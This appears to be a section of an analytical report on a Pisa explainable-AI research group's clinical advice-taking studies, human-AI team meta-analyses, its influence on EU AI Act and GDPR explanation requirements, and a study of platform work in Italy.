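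*Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, by Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, describes how DoctorXAI turns a rule from the decision tree into a sentence. A diagnosis scores 0.5 if it appears in the patient's last visit and 0.25 if it appears in the visit before, so one in both scores 0.75. In the paper's example, the model predicts a heart attack, and one requirement in the rule is that coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries) scores more than 0.375. DoctorXAI relaxes this threshold to 0.25 and writes that the disease "was diagnosed at least once in the last two visits".

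The sentence is much easier to read than the rule, but less strict. A patient with this diagnosis only in the visit before last would score 0.25, which fits the sentence but not the rule. The sentence therefore approximates the tree, which itself approximates the black box.

Panigutti, Beretta, Giannotti and Pedreschi (2022) tested whether these explanations affect health workers. The ERC grant funded the study, *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*. It used a judge-advisor design, in which one party gives advice and the other makes the decision. Each participant read a patient's history, estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future from 0 to 100%, then saw the AI's prediction and gave a second estimate. Everyone did this for two similar patients, once with the prediction alone and once with an explanation as well, and the researchers varied the order.

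The main measure was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |AI's advice − first estimate|

A nurse who raises her estimate from 40% to 60% when the AI's advice is 100% has a weight of advice of 20/60, or 0.33. A score of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

Panigutti and colleagues recruited 31 people through an online platform and analysed the answers of 28, including 20 nurses and five doctors. The median weight of advice was 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without one, a statistically significant difference. But participants' stated trust in the system, confidence in their estimates and intention to use the system did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

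Many participants disliked the explanations that had influenced them. One doctor had expected the explanation to make the decision easier but found the process "lengthy and arduous". Others worried that AI would replace them, even though the researchers had presented it as an adviser.

The researchers chose only patients for whom the AI was right, which limits the study more seriously than its size does. Moving towards the advice was always an improvement, so a participant who thought carefully about the explanation could get the same score as one who was merely impressed by it. The results show that explanations made people follow advice more, but they cannot show that people learned when to follow it. Panigutti and colleagues recognise this and mention over-reliance as a possible reading. Giannotti drew a stronger conclusion in her interview with the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti, where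 she took the results of such trials as a sign that explainable AI preserves and stimulates people's critical sense.

The co-design paper, published in December 2023, reports the same experiment with 41 people in the analysis, including 11 doctors and 26 nurses. The median weight of advice was 0.33 with an explanation and 0.12 without, and stated trust again did not differ significantly. The sample is probably an enlarged version of the first one, not an independent replication, because the method is identical and several participants' comments appear in both papers.

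The project's final report claims a much larger number, describing validation with more than 200 health professionals using the judge-advisor design. It also says that "this work" received an honourable mention at CHI 2022, where Panigutti and colleagues presented the first study. That award-winning study had 31 participants and the later paper had 45, which makes at most 76 in total. The project also published work on trust in the diagnosis of skin lesions, which may account for some of the difference.

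Panigutti and colleagues used the comments to redesign the interface. The new version first shows each patient's risk, then a written explanation if the doctor asks for one, then the relevant diagnoses and finally the full history. Disease codes, which many participants had found confusing, appear only in the last step. Ten members of the research team judged the new version easier to use, but no clinicians tested it.

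The redesign also left out information about how reliable the AI's advice was, which participants had asked for. The underlying model did not provide any. This is a significant gap given the group's own argument, since a doctor deciding whether to trust a prediction would probably benefit more from knowing how often such predictions are wrong than from seeing which diagnoses led to it.

### Whether people and AI do better together

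Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in performance with *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. People working with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger for decisions between fixed options (−0.27). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

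Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier one. They again found that people with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work, so individual figures may contain errors. The overall result is more credible because it agrees with the earlier, conventional analysis.

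This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That is good news for the Pisa group, but the gains may only reflect people following the AI more. If the AI is usually better than the person, following it more improves results even if people become no better at spotting its mistakes. The clinical studies found this kind of increase in advice-taking. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that the comparison is exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without them.

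Over-reliance is the main danger. Panigutti and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations failed to protect people from flawed algorithms, and others suggesting that explanations can worsen over-reliance on clinical systems. To support the group's argument, an experiment has to include wrong advice and show that explanations help people reject it while still accepting good advice.

Giannotti and Pedreschi came closest to answering this criticism in the 2023 conference paper, before either meta-analysis appeared. In it, Punzi and colleagues concede that other researchers have questioned the usual format of one recommendation plus one explanation, partly because it doesn't match how people make decisions. They would prefer a system that helps the user weigh all the plausible options. A doctor might see the evidence for and against three diagnoses, with the uncertainty of each, instead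 of a single diagnosis and its justification. The proposal is sensible, since a person who has to compare options cannot simply approve one, but the clinical studies did not test it.

The lab is continuing this work in TANGO, whose full title is "It takes two to tango: a synergistic approach to human-machine decision making".

The argument comes under more pressure as AI systems overtake experts at more tasks. In the 2024 meta-analysis, when people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than leaving the AI to decide (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks:

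| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest this is because people know when to overrule the machine if they are good at the task, but not if they are worse at it than the machine. If so, the group's argument depends on an ability that declines as the machine improves relative to its users. Explanations would then have to make up for expertise that the user lacks.

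Hybrid systems can still reduce errors. In the melanoma example, the model made fewer errors than the dermatologist (8.2 against 10 per 100 images), yet handing her the ten hardest images reduced the total. A less accurate partner can help if her mistakes fall on different cases from the model's and the system sends her the right cases. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, by contrast, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, although this comparison was also exploratory.

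The evidence undermines the idea that giving people the last word on every case makes decisions more accurate. Where the AI is clearly better, the case for human control has to rest on something other than accuracy, such as autonomy, accountability or the human ability to notice that a decision is unfair or illegal in its context. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing hybrid systems with people alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, and hybrid systems do well in that comparison. But anyone who defends human control on these grounds must accept some additional errors, which in medicine would harm patients.

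### Human-AI coevolution

Pedreschi and his co-authors look beyond one person making one decision to human-AI coevolution, which they define as a continuous process in which people and learning algorithms change each other. They focus on recommendation systems because these are on almost every online platform, whereas a diagnostic tool helps with one specific task.

People and algorithms influence each other in a feedback loop. People's choices become training data, the algorithm learns from it and makes recommendations, and those recommendations influence people's next choices. Technology has always changed people's behaviour, but Pedreschi and his co-authors argue that this now happens faster than ever because companies can retrain AI with little human oversight.

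In Buenos Aires, Giannotti cited a field experiment on film sales by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. Recommendations based on what similar customers had bought led individuals to discover a greater variety of films. But they also pushed everyone towards the same popular titles, so sales became more concentrated overall. Each customer could have received an accurate explanation ("people who bought this film also bought that one") and had no reason to object.

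Navigation apps create a similar problem. Giannotti and colleagues describe a study in which the lab simulated traffic in Milan, with drivers either following a commercial navigation service or deviating at random from the fastest route. When drivers followed the app blindly, they crowded onto the same roads in some parts of the city, which increased travel times and carbon dioxide emissions. Adding a controlled amount of randomness to the suggested routes spread the traffic out and reduced both, without making individual drivers worse off.

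Later simulations complicate this result. According to *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), services based on Google Maps and TomTom reduced Milan's emissions by 19–22% when every driver used them. Traffic still became more concentrated, and the share of emissions on high-capacity roads rose from about 10% to 26%. For most services in Florence, Milan and Rome, the environmental benefits disappeared once adoption passed a threshold between 60% and 80%. A TomTom service designed to save fuel followed much the same pattern. The evidence that navigation apps concentrate traffic is therefore stronger than the evidence that they increase pollution, because their effect on pollution depends on the city, the service and the number of users.

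Explanations can do little about congestion of this kind. An app could correctly show a driver that a route is the fastest, and she could be right to trust it, while thousands of others get the same advice. Giannotti and colleagues propose changing the algorithm to offer more varied routes, which would be up to the company or a regulator rather than the individual user. The traffic evidence comes from simulations. Giannotti acknowledged in her talk that few researchers have measured the social effects of AI through controlled trials with real users, which she called crucial but hard to conduct.

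## Influence on European policy for trustworthy AI

In their final report, the XAI project's researchers say they helped establish explainability requirements for systems under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. As support, the summary on CORDIS cites four publications and mentions work with legal and ethical experts, but it names no official, committee or article of the law. The researchers may mean that they helped lawmakers decide what the Act should require, or only that they helped engineers work out how to comply with it.

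### Policy before the project

Judging by the dates, the XAI project probably had limited influence on European policy for trustworthy AI. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and has applied it since May 2018. In April 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The XAI project started that autumn, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

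The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and explainability comes under transparency, one of their seven requirements. The lab adopted this vocabulary. In *Introduction to special issue on trustworthy artificial intelligence (Part II)* (2025), Giannotti and Pratesi use the same three components and add that each is necessary but not sufficient. In their 2023 overview of the lab's work, Giannotti and colleagues describe the rise of explanation methods "as a reaction" to the issues behind the GDPR and the guidelines, so the influence initially ran from policy to the project.

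The same overview misquotes the GDPR as promising "meaningful explanations of the logic involved". The regulation's wording is "meaningful information about the logic involved". The difference matters because lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage.

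### Traces of influence

The project's final report names no official text that cites its work, which would be the clearest evidence of influence. Laws do not cite research papers, so such a citation would have to be in guidance or a technical report. According to the final report, the lab's 2018 survey of explanation methods has more than 7,000 citations, and some may well be in official documents. But the survey predates the project, and a citation would show that officials had read it without showing that it changed a rule.

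The movement of researchers into European institutions is better documented. Cecilia Panigutti, who worked on DoctorXAI and the clinical studies, went on to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service. She and colleagues including Gomez Gutierrez and Soler Garrido wrote about its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which gives the Commission technical help in supervising very large online platforms and search engines under another law, the Digital Services Act.

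*The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, published in 2023 by Panigutti and her co-authors, argued that the proposed Act neither required explainable AI nor banned black boxes. The Act relied on transparency, including documentation, and on human oversight. Some people expected it to force companies to replace black boxes with transparent models, while others thought explanation methods would help companies comply. The paper noted that these methods were still under intense study and had technical limitations.

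Panigutti, the researcher from the Pisa group with the best-documented path into the Commission, concluded that the proposed Act did not require explainable AI. Her conclusion is hard to reconcile with the final report. The proposal her paper interpreted was already two years old. The final Act gives some people a right to an explanation but doesn't prescribe a technique. There is no documented evidence that Panigutti's move to the Commission affected the Act's wording.

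Pedreschi's route into policy was the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body of governments and experts. In CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, HumanE-AI-Net told the Commission that several of its researchers were GPAI experts and that GPAI had shortlisted the network among 30 promising initiatives in responsible AI. Because the network's own researchers were GPAI experts, the shortlisting is weak evidence of outside recognition. The network also held a panel on AI regulation with Eva Kaili, a member of the European Parliament, which shows contact with a lawmaker but doesn't show that it led to anything.

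Pedreschi's work at GPAI led to a specific legislative proposal. In July 2023 he, the New Zealand computer scientist Alistair Knott and others published GPAI's *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (2023). The report gives the experts' personal opinions and does not represent the views of GPAI or its members. A journal version followed in October. *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023) proposed that nobody should release a generative model to the public without demonstrating a reliable way to detect its output. Developers would also have to provide a public tool that could check any piece of content.

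The 2021 draft of the AI Act made the user of an AI system, not its provider, responsible for disclosing deepfakes, according to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Article 50 of the final Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable format and make it detectable. It does not specify a technique, according to *Transparency as Architecture* (2026). *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), which refers to the Commission's guidelines, interprets the requirement as including a duty to supply detection tools. Article 50 has applied since August 2026, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026).

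Like the proposal, Article 50 places the duty on providers and requires output to be detectable. It does not adopt the proposal's strictest requirement, that providers prove before release that detection is reliable, and the duty applies only as far as is technically feasible.

The proposal could plausibly have influenced the Act, because negotiators did not reach a political agreement until December 2023. But the idea was not unique to this group. Knott notes in *New provisions and methods for detecting AI-generated content* that the American president's executive order of October 2023 also dealt with content detection. The journal version had 12 authors, including the well-known AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, so any credit would be widely shared. Detecting AI-generated text is also a different problem from explaining a decision, so even a proven link would be little evidence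 of the ERC project's influence.

### What the law requires

The EU Court of Justice clarified the GDPR's phrase in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. The credit-card story in Giannotti's grant proposal describes much the same situation.

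The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her the extent to which different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, the company must give the information to the court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

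The GDPR provision covers decisions made solely by automated means. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those where a person makes the final decision:

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The organisation that controls the data | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The system's provider | Instructions on its abilities, limits and output | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
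| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's provider | A design that people can oversee effectively | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, such as a bank | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably from December 2027 in practice |

The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The December 2027 date applies to uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as credit scoring. The August 2028 date applies to AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as many medical devices.

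Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, so the date it starts to apply is less clear. But it covers only decisions based on Annex III systems, so it can hardly have much effect before the rules for those systems apply. This restriction also means that a patient may have no right under Article 86 to an explanation from a diagnostic tool like the ones the Pisa group studied.

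Most of the AI Act's duties fall on providers, but Article 86 binds deployers. Cutter's *Explain yourself* says this is because only the deployer knows what part the system played in a decision.

### Whether a LORE explanation would be enough

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to measure how well explanation methods meet the Act's requirements. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on several properties and decided which properties each article demands. For Article 86, they chose faithfulness to the model, robustness and brevity.

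They did not rate LORE. The closest method on their list is a decision tree that imitates a black box. It scores 2 for leaving out irrelevant factors and 3 for including all the relevant ones. Dividing by 5 and averaging gives 0.50 for faithfulness. For robustness, it scores 1 for stability and 2 for resistance to manipulation, which has half weight because Sovrano and colleagues think Article 86 demands it only in part:

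robustness = (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) / 1.5 = 0.27

Brevity gets 3 out of 5, or 0.60. The overall score is the average of the three categories, 0.46. The same calculation for other methods gives:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (short if-then rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
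| Decision tree | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

LORE combines a decision tree with counterfactuals, so it might score between the tree and DiCE. The lab's 2022 revision addresses stability, the tree's lowest-rated property.

These scores are rough because Sovrano and colleagues based them on published research instead of new tests, starting from ChatGPT's estimates and then revising every one. The team rates SHAP as far more faithful than LIME, but LIME did better than SHAP in the ILLUME experiments with rule-based classifiers. Sovrano and colleagues also warn that a high score doesn't prove legal compliance.

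LORE shows a rejected customer what would have changed the result, as the Court suggested, while SHAP shows how much each piece of data contributed to it. The scores don't measure this advantage of LORE. Sovrano and colleagues themselves recommend adding counterfactuals or rules to SHAP when the audience needs a simple explanation.

LORE's counterfactuals often don't alter the black box's decision. A bank could easily check for this by running the changed application through the model first and sending the advice only if the model accepts it.

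A checked LORE explanation could therefore supply much of what the GDPR requires and part of what Article 86 of the AI Act requires. It could not describe the AI's role in the procedure, such as whether an employee reviewed the score or simply approved it. It also would not satisfy the Act's Articles 13 and 14, which concern the whole system. A provider has to tell a hospital how accurate its model is and where it fails, and a rule about one patient does not contain that information. GLocalX, which summarises a whole model, is better suited to the technical documentation that Article 11 requires.

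### Objections to the legal use of explanations

Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that post-hoc methods are unsuitable for these legal duties. The company that gives an explanation and the person who receives it often have opposing interests. Different methods and settings often produce different explanations of the same decision, so the company can choose the one that suits it.

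Checking a counterfactual against the model does not solve this. Suppose a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had asked for less money, or if he had lived in another district. Both counterfactuals are true, but the bank has a reason to mention only the first, because the second might alert him to discrimination.

The Pisa group's best response is its work on auditing, which lets people outside the company examine a system. The project's publications on CORDIS include FairLens, for auditing black-box clinical systems, and FairShades, for auditing the fairness of systems that detect abusive language. Group members Francesca Naretto, Anna Monreale and Giannotti also published two papers in 2022 on how explanations of whole models can expose personal data. For instance, if a rule describes a single patient with a rare disease, publishing it could reveal her diagnosis.

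Audits are a good answer only if the auditor is independent and has access to the model. Söderlund's *High-risk AI transparency?* (2025) discusses "qualified transparency", in which companies disclose confidential information to oversight bodies but not to the public. The Court's solution for trade secrets follows similar logic. Qualified transparency would limit a company's ability to choose a convenient explanation, but adopting it means accepting much of Bordt and colleagues' argument, because the protection comes from the regulator's access rather than the explanation sent to the customer.

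In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt object to the EU's use of "trustworthy". They argue that the Act treats AI as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable, although trustworthiness and acceptable risk are different things. Claimants could have good reason to distrust a benefits agency even if the system it used met every rule on risk. Laux and colleagues also doubt that regulation can produce trust in this way, and warn that people may trust a system more or less than it deserves.

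The group's idea of calibrated trust answers that last concern, at least in principle. The three-part definition that Giannotti and Pratesi use is also broader than acceptable risk, since a system can be lawful without being ethical. But they leave conflicts between the components, which involve the hard political decisions, for "society" to resolve.

### Platform work in Italy

Giannotti's most recent contribution to a policy debate uses explainable AI as a research tool. In October 2026, she, Clara Punzi and Roberto Pellungrini joined the economists Valeria Cirillo and Dario Guarascio in writing *Platform Work in Italy Has Become a Trap for the Vulnerable*, an article for the website Social Europe about people who find work through apps such as Glovo. They report that the most precarious group grew from 2% to 54% of Italy's platform workers in three years.

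The figures come from a telephone survey by INAPP, Italy's public policy institute, with about 45,000 respondents in 2018 and 46,000 in 2021. Only 222 and 492 of them did platform work. Punzi, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Platform workers not by chance*, used an algorithm that groups similar people and found four profiles:

| Profile | Typical age | Typical area | Employment | Importance of platform income |
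|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltered youth | 25–29 | Centre and South | Not working or looking for work | Convenient |
| Accumulationists | 25–29 | North | Employed | Convenient |
| Vulnerable jobseekers | 30–39 | North | Looking for work | Important |
| Precarious workforce | 40–49 | South and islands | Part-time | Essential for basic needs |

They then trained models to distinguish platform workers from other people in non-standard jobs, and from other jobseekers under 50. They explained the models with SHAP rather than LORE. Among people in non-standard jobs, having a second job, high mortgage costs and postponed medical treatment were all associated with platform work. Among jobseekers, platform work was associated with moderate financial strain rather than the most severe.

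The headline figure needs caution because its starting point, two per cent of 222 people, is very uncertain, representing only four or five respondents before weighting. The survey also did not follow individuals over time, so it cannot show that platform work traps anyone. It included few migrants, though, and Punzi and colleagues think better coverage would probably have revealed more hardship.

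The data were also five years old when the article appeared. INAPP's 2024 survey found about 687,000 people with income from platforms, about 80,000 of whom worked through them continuously, according to Italian Network's *PIATTAFORME DIGITALI E LAVORO DI CURA* (2026). These categories differ from the four profiles, but the small share of continuous workers is another reason not to assume that the 54% figure still holds.

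Cirillo and colleagues want the government to monitor platform work systematically, strengthen social protection for jobseekers and people in non-standard jobs, support workers with caring responsibilities, and restore stable employment. Monitoring has the strongest case, because surveys that follow the same people over time would fill the main gap in the evidence. The call to restore stable employment needs support from other research, since SHAP shows which characteristics a model associates with platform work but can't show what would happen if the government changed employment law.
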